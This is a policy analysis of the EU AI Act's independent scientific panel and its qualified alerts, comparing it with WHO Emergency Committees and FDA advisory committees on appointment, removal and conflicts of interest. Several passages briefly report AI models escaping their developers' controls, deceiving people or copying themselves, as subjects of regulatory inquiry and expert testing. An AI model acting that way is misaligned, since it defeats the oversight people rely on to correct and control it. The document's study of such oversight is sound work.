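# Independent scientific panels that alert regulators to dangerous AI capabilities

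## What expert alert panels are and how the three main examples work

An expert alert panel is a group of outside scientists who give a public authority a formal judgement about a danger. Members usually keep their jobs in universities and research institutes, and serve for a fixed term or for a single emergency. The authority, not the panel, has the power to ban a product, close a border or fine a company. The panel has influence because the authority must receive its judgement and then decide what to do about it.

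The newest of these panels is the European Union's. Under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts can send the European Commission, the EU's executive, a "qualified alert", which is a reasoned warning about one of the large AI models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Two kinds of public health committee have done similar work for much longer. The World Health Organization (WHO), the health agency of the United Nations, convenes Emergency Committees to advise on whether an outbreak or other event is an international health emergency. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medicines may be sold in the United States, asks advisory committees of doctors, statisticians and other specialists about particular products. The EU panel has had members only since June 2026, so most of the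 evidence on how scientists and regulators behave in such arrangements comes from the health committees.

### Why a regulator would want the warning

The most obvious reason for a panel is that the regulator lacks some of the expertise it needs. When the European Commission's powers over AI models began on 2 August 2026, its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A team that size can include several very good evaluators of language models, but probably not a leading specialist in every field where a model might do harm. The Commission chose panel members for expertise in areas as different as offensive hacking, the security of the companies' own systems, the testing of model capabilities and the measurement of computing power. Few people can both judge whether a model gives real help to an attacker and estimate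 how much computation went into training it. In the Act's preamble, legislators linked the panel to the need to monitor general-purpose models (European Commission, *Recital 151*). The panel does not greatly enlarge the regulator's workforce, though, because its members also have other jobs and a task normally goes to just three of them, a rapporteur who leads it and two contributors.

A regulator that needed only knowledge could hire consultants or ask the companies. But the company that built a model, which knows the most about it, also has the most to lose from a warning. Under the Act's rules for the panel, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 68* reproduces, every member must be independent of any provider, meaning any company or body that develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market under its own name. Members must also publish a declaration of interests. Many of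 the people who best understand the most advanced models have worked for or with the companies that make them, so a rule strict enough to remove all suspicion of bias would also exclude much of the expertise.

Distance from politics matters because the AI Act has several purposes that can conflict. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the purposes in the Act's opening article include protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, promoting the uptake of AI, supporting innovation and ensuring a working internal market. An official who has to serve all of these may find reasons to withhold bad news about a model that European firms already depend on. A scientist whose only task is to assess the risk has fewer such reasons, and Article 68 forbids panel members to seek or take instructions from anyone.

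It is less clear how much distance this gives the panel from the Commission in practice. The members advise the Commission and are free to reach their own conclusions, but they depend on it for almost everything else. The Commission selects them, appoints the chair and can dismiss an expert who breaks the rules on independence or confidentiality. It also supplies the secretariat, which the AI Office runs jointly with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service.

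A formal warning also leaves a record. A dated, reasoned document backed by a majority of a public body is harder to forget than a scientist's phone call to an official. If harm follows, members of parliament, journalists and courts can ask what the regulator did in the weeks after the warning arrived. This pressure works fully only when outsiders know that the warning exists. FDA committees usually meet in public, so outsiders can learn of their warnings. The EU panel's warnings are less certain to become public. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which sets out the panel's detailed rules, the secretariat publishes opinions and recommendations except where publication would disclose trade secrets, confidential business information or "strategic interests of the Union". A warning about an advanced model will often rest on such material.

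A mistaken formal warning can also do damage. Customers may drop a model, and a company's share price may fall, before anyone has established that the danger is real. The Commission cited the possible consequences for the provider as its reason for requiring at least a simple majority of the panel's members to support every alert. Officials who would rather not act can also wait for the panel and treat the absence of a warning as permission to do nothing.

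### The terms of the AI Act

The EU panel mainly monitors general-purpose AI models. The Act defines such a model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can go into many other products. This covers the model behind a general chatbot but not a program that only reads X-rays. The definition excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before it places them on the market. This exception matters because a dangerous capability may well appear first in a company's own tests, months before any customer sees the model.

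Within this group, the Act singles out models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and can spread at scale through the chain of products built on them. The risk must also have a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The most capable models are those with high-impact capabilities, which, in the wording Osborne Clarke reproduces, match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. The threshold therefore rises as the leading models improve.

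The European Commission's *Article 51* sets out two ways a model can enter the systemic-risk class. The model qualifies if technical evaluation finds that it has high-impact capabilities, and it is presumed to have them if its training took more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is one elementary calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining a million billion operations a second, would perform 10^25 operations in less than twelve days.

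A compute threshold is useful because a company can count operations before it knows what the model can do. But the count is an imperfect proxy for capability. Developers learn to get more from the same computation, so a model below the threshold may come to do what only models above it could do before. Legislators foresaw some of this and gave the Commission the power to amend the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model as part of the class if it decides that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact, however much computation its training used. It can do this on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the panel, and it considers criteria such as the number of parameters (the adjustable values that a model learns in training), the size of the training data and the number of registered users. The provider of a designated model has extra duties, which include assessing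 and reducing the model's risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model against cyber attack, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains.

The Commission can already designate a model without waiting for the scientists, but an alert gives it a reason to look at a particular model now and makes inaction somewhat embarrassing.

Alerts go to the AI Office, which the Act defines as a function of the Commission, treating every reference to the office as a reference to the Commission. An EU alert therefore goes directly to the Union's political executive, without passing through an independent safety regulator. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act and expanded the office's work by giving it sole responsibility, with some exceptions,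 for supervising AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Under the amended Article 51, a qualified alert can still lead to designation.

The AI Board consists of representatives of the member states. The Commission must inform the Board before using its powers in response to an alert, but does not need the Board's consent. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a Board meeting on 18 November 2026 at which leaders of the panel discussed with member states how the two bodies' work might fit together. Members of a separate Advisory Forum represent the interests of companies, researchers and civil society groups, whereas panel members serve in a personal capacity. The Forum has no power to issue alerts.

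Alerts are only one of the panel's jobs. Article 68(3) also gives it the following work:

- helping to develop methods for evaluating what models and systems can do, including benchmarks, which are standard tests
- advising the AI Office on how to classify models and systems, including which models present systemic risk
- contributing to the AI Office's tools and templates
- supporting national market surveillance authorities, the bodies that police products on sale, when they ask for help or investigate across borders
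- assisting the AI Office when one country's restriction on an AI system leads to a dispute at EU level

Most of this is ordinary technical advice, which will probably take up most of the members' time. The advice can still affect enforcement, even in an inquiry that was opened without an alert. In the autumn of 2026, panel members contributed questions to the formal requests for information that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which models had escaped their controls, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

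### The two health bodies

The WHO's Emergency Committee operates under the International Health Regulations, a treaty on the international spread of disease that binds almost every country. The Director-General, who heads the WHO, decides whether an event is a "public health emergency of international concern", meaning an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the spread of disease and may call for a coordinated response. When an event looks serious enough, the Director-General convenes a committee on it, choosing experts from a standing roster. The country where the event is happening can present its case to the committee. The committee then advises on whether the event is an emergency and on temporary recommendations to governments, for instance on surveillance or travel. If the emergency continues, the committee meets again to advise on whether to end it. Amendments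 have since added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency", which the Director-General also declares.

Committees of this sort are each set up in response to one event, and their central question hardly changes between outbreaks. Their work is therefore easier to compare over time than the EU panel's will be, since an AI alert might concern hacking in one case and a model's resistance to human control in another.

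FDA advisory committees do more routine work. Each covers a field, such as vaccines or cancer drugs, and the agency calls a meeting when it wants outside advice, typically on whether to approve a particular product. FDA staff and the company each present their analysis of the trial data, and members of the public can speak. The committee then discusses the agency's questions and often votes on them. The Federal Advisory Committee Act, which governs outside committees across the US federal government, requires, among other things, balanced membership and meetings that are open unless there is a legal ground for closing them. The FDA can approve a drug that its committee voted against, refuse one that the committee supported, or decide without consulting a committee.

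The FDA's experts have an advantage over the other two bodies because, by the time they meet, the company has had to run trials and hand over the results in order to sell the drug. An Emergency Committee works with whatever governments have reported in the first days of an outbreak. The EU panel may be worried about a model that is already on sale and whose developer has given the panel no information.

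| | EU scientific panel | WHO Emergency Committee | FDA advisory committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | AI Act, Articles 68 and 90, and Implementing Regulation 2025/454 | International Health Regulations | Federal Advisory Committee Act |
| Who convenes it | The Commission, which appoints members for two years | The WHO Director-General, for a particular event | The FDA, usually for a particular product |
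| Who can start an inquiry | Panel members themselves, or the AI Office; national authorities can ask for help through the AI Office | The Director-General | The FDA |
| What it produces | Qualified alerts, opinions and recommendations | Advice on whether an event is an emergency, and on temporary recommendations | Answers to the FDA's questions, often with a vote |
| Who decides | The Commission, through the AI Office | The Director-General | The FDA |
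| Does the result bind? | No, but the AI Office must evaluate an alert and either launch measures or close it | No | No |

### Who gets to ask the question

The three bodies are similar in most rows of the table. All of them advise, and someone else decides. They differ in who can start the process. Article 7 of the panel's implementing regulation allows members to start preparing a qualified alert "at any time" and on their own initiative. An Emergency Committee cannot meet on an outbreak until the Director-General convenes it, and an FDA committee does not choose which drug it reviews or write the questions it answers.

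The power to choose the question matters because a regulator that fears the answer can delay asking or ask something narrower. A health expert who thinks the WHO is moving too slowly can write to a newspaper or lobby a government, but has no official channel that obliges the Director-General to reply. Twenty worried members of the EU panel can start to use such a channel by drafting an alert and trying to persuade eleven more colleagues, since 31 votes make a majority of a full panel. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, they need reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions of Article 51, but nobody in the Commission has to share their suspicion.

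The panel can open an inquiry on its own initiative but may find it hard to finish one without the AI Office's help. Under the same implementing regulation, the Commission pays rapporteurs and contributors only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so a group that decides by itself to investigate a model is not paid. This hardly matters for a short memorandum, but it might deter people with full-time jobs elsewhere from taking on several weeks of testing and drafting. The members also cannot compel a company to hand over documents and must request them through the AI Office.

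Another advantage of being asked is that the panel has to answer. When the Director-General convenes an Emergency Committee, the committee must consider the event and give its view, and even a finding of "not an emergency" comes with reasons that others can criticise. If the EU panel issues no alert about a model, outsiders will not be able to tell whether members studied the model and were satisfied, were divided, lacked evidence, or never looked, unless the panel finds some way to record the cases it considered and dropped. A panel that chooses its own questions also needs to scan for them regularly, and the rules do not establish a routine for doing so.

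### How the EU set up its panel

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It required a scientific panel but left the details to the Commission, which adopted the implementing regulation on 7 March 2025. On 16 June, the Commission called for 60 experts to apply by 14 September. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025), applicants needed a doctorate or equivalent experience and had to be independent of any AI provider. Quotas by nationality also applied.

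The Act's rules for general-purpose models were due to take effect on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission would gain full powers to investigate and enforce them. In July, while the call was still open, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that the Commission meant to rely on the panel's alerts in the meantime. It believed that the AI Office could respond to an alert by assessing a model's risks and capabilities, even with few formal tools. The Commission also meant the prospect of an alert to give companies some reason to sign a voluntary code of practice before fines became possible.

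The panel's alerts were supposed to stand in for enforcement during the twelve months before the Commission's own powers began, but even a quick selection would have left the first months uncovered. Applications closed six weeks into that year, and the Commission still had to sift them, check for conflicts of interest and balance nationalities. It announced the 60 members on 1 June 2026, in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), more than eight months after applications closed. As a result, nobody could issue an alert for the first ten months. The panel then had two months before the Commission's powers began, and a new body of 60 people needs much of that time to choose a chair and agree how to vote.

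The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, from Ireland, as chair and Nicolas Moës, from Belgium, as vice-chair. The panel recommends candidates for these posts, and the Commission appoints them. On 9 October 2026, the panel held a special meeting on incidents of loss of control, on whether people can still monitor what advanced models are doing, and on AI that improves itself. It first met in person on 23 November in Brussels, almost six months after the members' appointment, and spent the afternoon working out the scope of its initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control.

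## Appointing and removing panel members

Every member of the EU panel applied through the Commission's open call. After consulting the AI Board, the Commission chose to appoint 60 members, the maximum allowed.

The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) asked for expertise in at least one of eight areas, nearly all of them specific to general-purpose models. One area covered chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, and another covered the ways a model might deceive people or copy itself. Applicants sent a CV, a letter of up to two pages and a declaration of interests. They could add a statement from a public authority vouching for their expertise, which gave national governments an informal way to favour a candidate.

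The Commission had to consider nationality as well as merit when it chose the panel's 60 members. Article 3 of the European Commission's implementing regulation requires at least one national, and allows no more than three, from each EU member state and from Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, the non-EU members of the European Economic Area (EEA). The minimum does not apply if a country has no qualified applicants or if following it would leave gaps in the panel's expertise. Nationals of these 30 countries must fill at least four-fifths of the seats. Between two equally qualified candidates, the Commission prefers the one from the underrepresented gender. Qualified applicants who are not selected go on a reserve list, which lasts as long as the panel's term.

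The Commission can renew members' two-year terms. No rule covers what happens if the Commission declines to appoint the chair or vice-chair that a simple majority of the panel recommends.

### National quotas and expertise in advanced AI

Zenner (2025), in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, objected to the quotas while the Commission was still reviewing applications. Kai Zenner runs the office of Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, and took part in the technical-level negotiations on the AI Act. He wrote that the member states forced the quotas on the Commission, which needed their approval for the implementing regulation. He doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus would each have someone ready to judge the most advanced models, and he urged the Commission to use the exceptions in the rules.

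His larger complaint was about the experts such procedures tend to produce. He wrote that earlier European expert groups had consisted of AI generalists who were involved in public debate but had little contact with the technology. He wanted people who had tested general-purpose models from outside the companies that build them, and he wanted many of them to be in their twenties and thirties because he thought they would actually do the work.

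The European Commission's list of members allows a partial test of whether the nationality rules limited its choices. Of the 60 members, 49 are EU or EEA nationals, one more than the four-fifths minimum of 48. All 27 member states, Iceland and Norway have at least one member. Liechtenstein has none, so the Commission used the exceptions to the national minimum at most once. Seven countries (Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden) reached the limit of three, and sixteen have one member each. Meeting the national minimum took 29 seats, and the Commission had more choice in filling the other 31. It filled eleven of the twelve seats open to other nationalities, with members from Australia, Canada, China, Egypt, Switzerland, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and the United States. Because it could have appointed one more such member, the four-fifths rule probably kept nobody out.

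The list does not name employers, but the Commission says that most members work in academia and the others in bodies linked to the public sector, independent research or civil society. Some members are well known for the kind of work Zenner had in mind. Marius Hobbhahn, a German, co-founded Apollo Research, which tests advanced models for deceptive behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk, a Swede, has worked at METR, which measures what AI agents can do on their own. Mantas Mazeika, a Lithuanian, led the work on HarmBench, a standard test of whether models refuse dangerous requests. All three count towards the European share, so the quotas did not exclude them. Such evaluators often have professional ties to the companies, which Zenner thought acceptable if enough other members had none.

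ELLIS, a European network of machine-learning researchers, counted ten of its affiliates on the panel (ELLIS, 2026). Their affiliation is good evidence of technical quality but weaker evidence of experience with the largest models, since much academic machine learning has little to do with such models.

Other members come from non-technical fields. Michèle Finck is a lawyer, Judith Simon a philosopher and Jakub Growiec an economist. The quotas don't fully explain their presence, because Germany and Poland each have three members and the regulation asks for expertise in fundamental rights and the effects of AI as well as in the technology. The national minimum probably mattered most among the sixteen countries with one member, though the expertise of those members also varies. Ireland's member is the panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has studied extreme risks from AI for many years.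 Iceland's is Halldóra Mogensen, a former member of its parliament whose public career has been in politics.

Zenner's fear that the quotas would shut out specialists has mostly not come true. It is harder to judge whether the quotas lowered the panel's average expertise. The Commission does not have to publish the reserve list, so outsiders cannot compare the people it appointed with those it passed over. The average matters because a dozen excellent evaluators could draft an alert but would need the votes of many colleagues who had never tested the kind of model concerned.

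National balance has more advantages than Zenner allows. The panel has to help national market surveillance authorities as well as the AI Office, and an official in Riga or Valletta may find it easier to consult someone who knows how the local administration works. Models can also behave differently in smaller languages, which English-speaking researchers are likely to miss. The limit of three also guards against the appearance of national bias. France is home to Mistral, one of the few European companies that build large general-purpose models, and if a quarter of the panel were French, it would be hard to defend a decision to issue or withhold an alert about a French model. Finally, the governments represented on the AI Board would find it easier to dismiss a warning from a panel dominated by two or three countries.

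A member's nationality is often a poor guide to what the member knows, although these arguments assume it is a good one. Researchers move, and several members have made their careers far from the country listed beside their name. Members are also not allowed to take instructions, so a Latvian member is not there to represent Latvia. The quotas may do more to make the panel acceptable to national governments than to improve its knowledge of their countries.

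### Choosing experts before or after the question is known

The WHO's Director-General chooses a committee of experts for each event from a roster. Every country in the treaty can have one expert added to the roster. The Director-General chooses members for the expertise the event requires, with some regard to geography, and at least one should be an expert nominated by the affected country. The committee elects its own chair, which the EU panel cannot do.

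This method matches the members' expertise to the question, so a committee on Ebola can consist of people who have worked on Ebola. But the Director-General knows the question before choosing the members, and many of the experts on the roster will already have expressed a view on it. A Director-General who wanted a particular answer could make it more likely just by choosing certain members.

The FDA chooses most members in advance, appointing them to standing committees, usually for up to four years. It often adds temporary voting members who know the disease or type of product under review. The EU panel is closest to this approach, since the Commission chose all 60 members before anyone knew which company's model the first alert would concern. But the Commission appoints the rapporteur and contributors for each task after the subject is known, and it must consult the chair but does not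 need the chair's agreement.

### Who can dismiss a member of the EU panel

The implementing regulation deals with dismissal in three places, and the call for applications adds a further ground.

| Provision | Who can dismiss | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4(2) | The Commission | The member resigns, or no longer meets the conditions on independence, confidentiality or professional secrecy |
| Article 10(5) | The AI Office | The member delegates the work, has a contract or job with an AI provider that could affect independence, or fails to declare interests and keep the declaration up to date |
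| Article 13(4) | The Commission | The member discloses confidential information or breaks the rules on classified material |
| The 2025 call | The Commission | The member is "no longer capable of contributing effectively to the group's deliberations" |

All three articles concern a member's conduct and circumstances. None of them lets the Commission dismiss a scientist for being wrong, being a nuisance or voting for an alert the Commission did not want. The call for applications contains a much looser ground, failure to contribute effectively, which the Commission could use to remove a member it found quarrelsome. The member could reply that a call for applications cannot add to the grounds in a regulation, and would have a fair case, though the regulation does not describe its list as complete.

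Article 10(5) is the provision most open to abuse. Members must declare anything that "may reasonably be perceived" to compromise their independence, including the circumstances of close relatives, and must update the declaration whenever something changes. Almost anyone with a busy career will eventually leave something out or update late. The AI Office, which also receives the panel's alerts, judges whether a member has done so. In theory, officials embarrassed by an alert could search its rapporteur's declarations for an omission or late update.

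When the Commission removes a member, the regulation does not require it to hear the member first, consult the chair or publish its reasons. General EU law does give people a right to be heard before an EU institution takes a measure against them, and they can challenge the decision in the EU courts. A court case could easily last longer than the rest of the member's two-year term.

### The removal of the US vaccine committee

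The recent history of the US Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) shows what can happen when panel members have little protection against removal. ACIP advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Its advice is unusually influential because health insurers must pay in full for the vaccines it recommends.

On 9 June 2025, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices. He named the first replacements two days later. *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Murphy, 2026), a federal judge's ruling in the resulting lawsuit, describes the previous appointment process, which took about two years. Officials wrote to some 30 affiliated organisations and many other contacts, candidates submitted letters of recommendation and conflict-of-interest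 forms, and a steering committee reviewed the applications. The 2025 process took less than four months, even if Kennedy started it when he took office, and the government skipped the usual public notice.

In June 2025 the new members voted to end the use of thimerosal, a preservative, in flu vaccines. In September they withdrew the routine recommendation for COVID vaccines, and in December they voted 8 to 3 to leave the decision on hepatitis B vaccination at birth to parents when the mother tests negative. The CDC put all three votes into effect. Kennedy had also excluded outside medical organisations from the working groups that review the evidence before a vote.

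The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced" in its points of view and in relation to its work. The government argued that all the new members had advanced degrees and that together their expertise covered many clinical and research fields. Judge Murphy accepted that many had expertise in some field, but ACIP's charter calls for expertise in vaccines, and he found that at most six of the 15 members then serving had meaningful experience with them. The others included a psychiatrist, a transplant surgeon and a professor of operations management. On 16 March 2026, Murphy concluded that the medical groups would probably win. His order suspended 13 appointments, the new committee's votes and a revised childhood vaccine schedule, according to AAI's *Federal Court Blocks U.S. Vaccine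 Policy Overhaul* (2026).

The order did not reinstate the 17 people Kennedy had dismissed. The medical groups had successfully challenged the quality of the replacements, which left ACIP almost empty. BioWorld's *Judge pauses Kennedy’s changes to ACIP, vaccine schedules* quotes the judge as asking, "How can a committee meet without nearly the entirety of its membership?"

The government accepted the loss of the votes and the schedule and appealed only against the block on its appointees. Its lawyers complained that a single judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system" (Woodward and Zorn, 2026, *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*). The appeal court heard the case on 6 October 2026 (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*). The government argued that ACIP could not meet because the court might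 block any new appointee as well. Some of the judges had doubts about the order, and Chief Judge David Barron said it gave no explanation of why the law allowed such a block. By then ACIP had cancelled two meetings and was likely to cancel a third.

Sixteen months after the dismissals, the United States had no working vaccine committee. A court had stopped the replacements, but only after nine months and three sets of votes, and it had not rebuilt the committee. An official who only wanted less independent advice might find an empty committee acceptable.

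### Taking advice from someone else

A government can also leave a committee in place and bypass it, as happened with the childhood schedule that Murphy suspended. In January 2026 the CDC's acting head cut the number of vaccines routinely recommended for children from 17 to 11. The acting head followed the recommendation of three other senior health officials and did not consult ACIP, even though Kennedy had by then chosen its members.

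Since 2025, while its formal advisory committees have met less often, the FDA has held public discussions with "expert panels" on subjects including talc, hormone treatment for menopause and antidepressants in pregnancy. FDA leaders picked the participants for each discussion. These panels are not legally advisory committees. An agency can avoid the Federal Advisory Committee Act, including its requirement for balanced membership, by asking participants for individual opinions rather than joint advice.

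The panels hold no binding vote and in principle only let the FDA hear from people it finds interesting, but they can make a later decision easier. The panel on hormone treatment met in July 2025, and in November the FDA announced that it would remove the most prominent warnings from those products, without first consulting a formal committee. The decision may have been right on the evidence, since many specialists had long thought the warnings too broad. But people watching several professors speak at an FDA-branded event would not easily notice that the agency did not have to invite anyone who disagreed.

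### What the Commission could and could not do

The Commission could not lawfully dismiss the EU panel's members in a single day, as Kennedy did with ACIP's, because it would need a ground under the rules for removing each one. It would then have to fill the vacancies from the reserve list, made up of applicants who met the criteria in the same open call, or publish a new call. In choosing replacements, it must aim to keep the panel's expertise, nationalities and gender balance roughly as they were. The EU panel would also be harder to bypass than ACIP, because its members can prepare an alert without being asked.

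The protection weakens considerably when the term ends. All 60 terms end in mid-2028. The Commission does not have to renew any member or explain a decision not to, and it can give the next panel fewer seats. A member who wants a second term may therefore hesitate to press an unwelcome alert that spring. Staggered terms, with a third of the seats opening at a time, would make it much harder to replace a whole panel quietly.

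The rules are not very secure either. Only the EU's legislators can change the AI Act's requirement for a scientific panel, but the grounds for dismissal and the reserve list are in an implementing regulation, which the Commission can amend with the approval of the member states and without a vote in Parliament. Similarly, US federal regulations required agencies to have a plan for balanced membership when they set up or renewed a committee. The government removed that requirement in December 2025, during the dispute over Kennedy's replacement of ACIP members.

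Outsiders would also find it harder to go to court. The medical groups in the ACIP case could rely on a statute that requires balance, and the judges accepted that an unbalanced committee harmed them. EU law has rules on panel members' nationality and expertise but does not require a balance of viewpoints, and the EU courts rarely let an organisation challenge a decision that does not concern it directly and individually. The regulation also does not prevent the Commission from inviting a few like-minded experts to a separate discussion, as the FDA has done, and quoting them against an alert.

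The Commission also supplies the panel's secretariat, so it might be able to quiet the panel without using its powers to appoint and remove members. FDA and WHO staff run their experts' meetings too, but the arrangement matters more for the EU panel, which is supposed to be able to raise matters the Commission would rather avoid. Under Article 6, the secretariat identifies and manages members' conflicts of interest and monitors whether the panel follows its rules of procedure. If members want to hold a hearing with outside witnesses, the chair has to ask the secretariat to organise it.

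The Joint Research Centre's role in this work may reduce the problem because its scientists do not enforce the Act, though they are not accountable to the panel.

The secretariat's greatest power is over the panel's rules of procedure, which cover how members vote and can add more specific steps for issuing an alert. Under Article 8, the panel adopts these rules by simple majority, but only "on a proposal by and in agreement with the Secretariat". The panel therefore cannot adopt a faster procedure for urgent dangers, or require itself to record the cases it has dropped, unless the Commission staff in the secretariat agree. The staff cannot impose a slower procedure either, because a majority of the members must vote for it.

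## Judging members' conflicts of interest

The European Commission's call for applications defines a conflict of interest as an interest that may compromise a member's capacity to act independently and in the public interest, or that people may reasonably perceive as doing so. Because the definition depends on the member's circumstances and not their conduct, someone who has never biased a judgement in a company's favour can still have a conflict. The Commission has to deal with it before anyone knows how that person would have voted.

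The Commission's October 2024 draft of the panel's implementing regulation would have required members to have no conflict of interest at all. According to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025), the final version required only independence from AI providers. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers see EU Commission finalize panel of scientific experts* (2025) also lists conflicts of interest among the sensitive matters on which the text changed significantly. The draft rule would have been very hard to apply, since a definition that includes perceived conflicts covers almost anyone who has worked on advanced models. Article 68(4) of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires the AI Office to "actively manage and prevent" potential conflicts, and the word "manage" implies that some will remain.

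### What members have to declare

Applicants to the EU panel filled in a form with eight questions, four of which cover the previous five years. They had to list jobs, consultancies and unpaid posts with any organisation that has an interest in the panel's field, and any role in such an organisation's internal decisions or scientific advisory board. Miles Brundage, one of the American members, left OpenAI in late 2024, so that job falls well within the five years. It does not disqualify him, because members are barred from working for a provider only from their application to the end of their term.

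Research support counts even if it went to the applicant's institution, and it includes non-monetary help, so free access to a model or donated computing time probably belongs on the form.

The form covers shares only if a member's current holding in one company is worth more than €10,000 or carries at least 5% of the votes. Someone with €9,000 in each of five AI companies could truthfully answer no. But Article 10(3) of the European Commission's implementing regulation sets no minimum for the interests members must declare, and €45,000 spread across the industry might well raise reasonable doubts about a member.

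Applicants also had to declare the interests of close family members, which the form defines as a spouse or registered partner, children and parents. This definition excludes siblings and partners who are neither married nor registered. AI safety is a small field in which couples often work at related organisations, so an unregistered partner's job at a leading company could matter more than a parent's shares. The final question covers anything else that others could see as undermining independence, and it ought to reveal such a job if the applicant thinks of it.

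Another question concerns expert testimony and posts in which the applicant has defended an opinion in the panel's field. Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research and a member of the EU panel, testified to the US Senate on misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend), according to a banner on the company's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Few people would call that a conflict, but a company facing an alert he wrote might say that he had made up his mind in advance.

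The Commission publishes a member's declarations only while the member serves, and it marks the files so that search engines don't list them. Anyone who wants to compare members' interests with their votes several years later may need copies saved while the declarations were still online.

### Contracts that "could affect" independence

The regulation and the call differ on what disqualifies a member. Article 10(2) of the regulation prohibits members from having an employment or contractual relationship with a provider during their term "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". The call omits this condition and rules out any employment by, or contract with, a provider.

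Whether the call is stricter than Article 10(2) may depend on a comma. In careful English, "which" after a comma usually adds a remark about whatever came before, so Article 10(2) might forbid all such jobs and contracts on the ground that they could affect independence. The call would then repeat the rule. If Article 10(2) instead forbids only the contracts that could affect independence, the call is stricter than the law. The regulation has 24 equally authentic language versions, so a court would compare them before relying on English punctuation.

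The looser reading is more practical because the AI Act's definition of a provider includes any body that puts its own AI system into service, even without selling it, as well as companies like OpenAI and Google. A university that builds a chatbot for its students is probably a provider, and every professor there is its employee. A researcher who pays for a monthly subscription to Claude has a contract with Anthropic. The Commission is unlikely to have meant to exclude these people, since most of the members it appointed work in academia.

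A company that gives a research grant usually signs the agreement with the university, so the professor who runs the project has no personal contract with the company. If the same company gives the professor a personal fellowship, or pays them directly to attack a model and look for weaknesses, there is a contract and the professor is ineligible under the call, even though they might well feel equally grateful for a research grant.

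| Interest | Does it disqualify a member? | Does it belong on the declaration form? |
|---|---|---|
| Job with a provider during the term | Yes, though the regulation may allow exceptions | Yes |
| Personal contract with a provider during the term | Yes under the call; under the regulation, perhaps only if it could affect independence | Yes, if it is a professional relationship |
| Company grant to the member's university | Not automatically | Yes, for the past five years |
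| Shares in a provider | Not automatically | Yes, above €10,000 in one company or 5% of its votes |
| Employer's contract with a provider | Not automatically | Probably, as research support or under the catch-all question |
| Donation to the employer from an investor in AI companies | Not automatically | Only clearly so if an organisation with an interest in the field made the gift |

The last row matters because philanthropists fund much of the research on AI safety, and some of them have also invested in AI companies. An applicant whose institute receives money from a foundation would normally list the foundation, but the form has no question about what the foundation's founder owns. The question on research support covers only organisations, so an applicant could leave out funding from an individual.

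### Who reviews the declarations

The AI Office checks applications against public information such as the applicant's publications. Answering "yes" on the form does not by itself disqualify an applicant. If the Commission's reviewers find a conflict, they can refuse to appoint the applicant or appoint them with restrictions. They can exclude a member from particular meetings or from drafting, or require the member to abstain from a discussion or vote.

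After members join the panel, the secretariat must identify and manage their conflicts of interest, and the Commission must consider those conflicts when it chooses members for a task. The Commission must also consider them if it hires a member to evaluate a model on its behalf, and it must give the member's current panel task to someone else if the two jobs might clash. These checks work best when the Commission assigns the task. When members start an alert on their own initiative, nobody has to choose them for the work, so a conflict among its drafters might come to light only if the secretariat notices it or a colleague objects.

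The regulation requires the Commission to publish members' declarations but not what its reviewers concluded from them. A reader who finds a Google grant on a member's form cannot tell whether the member later sat out a discussion of Gemini. The panel could require a public record of such decisions in its rules of procedure, if the secretariat agreed. The European Commission's *Rules of procedure of the AI HLG*, written for an earlier expert group on AI, contained a smaller safeguard that would also be worth copying. The chair reminded members at the first meeting of every year to report any change in their interests.

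Recusal means that a member stands aside from a particular matter. Strict recusal makes every alert harder to issue, even if the absent members would have supported it. An alert needs 31 votes from a full panel of 60, and the regulation does not appear to lower that number when some members have to abstain. If ten stood aside, 31 of the remaining 50, or 62%, would have to vote in favour.

### Members whose employers work inside the companies

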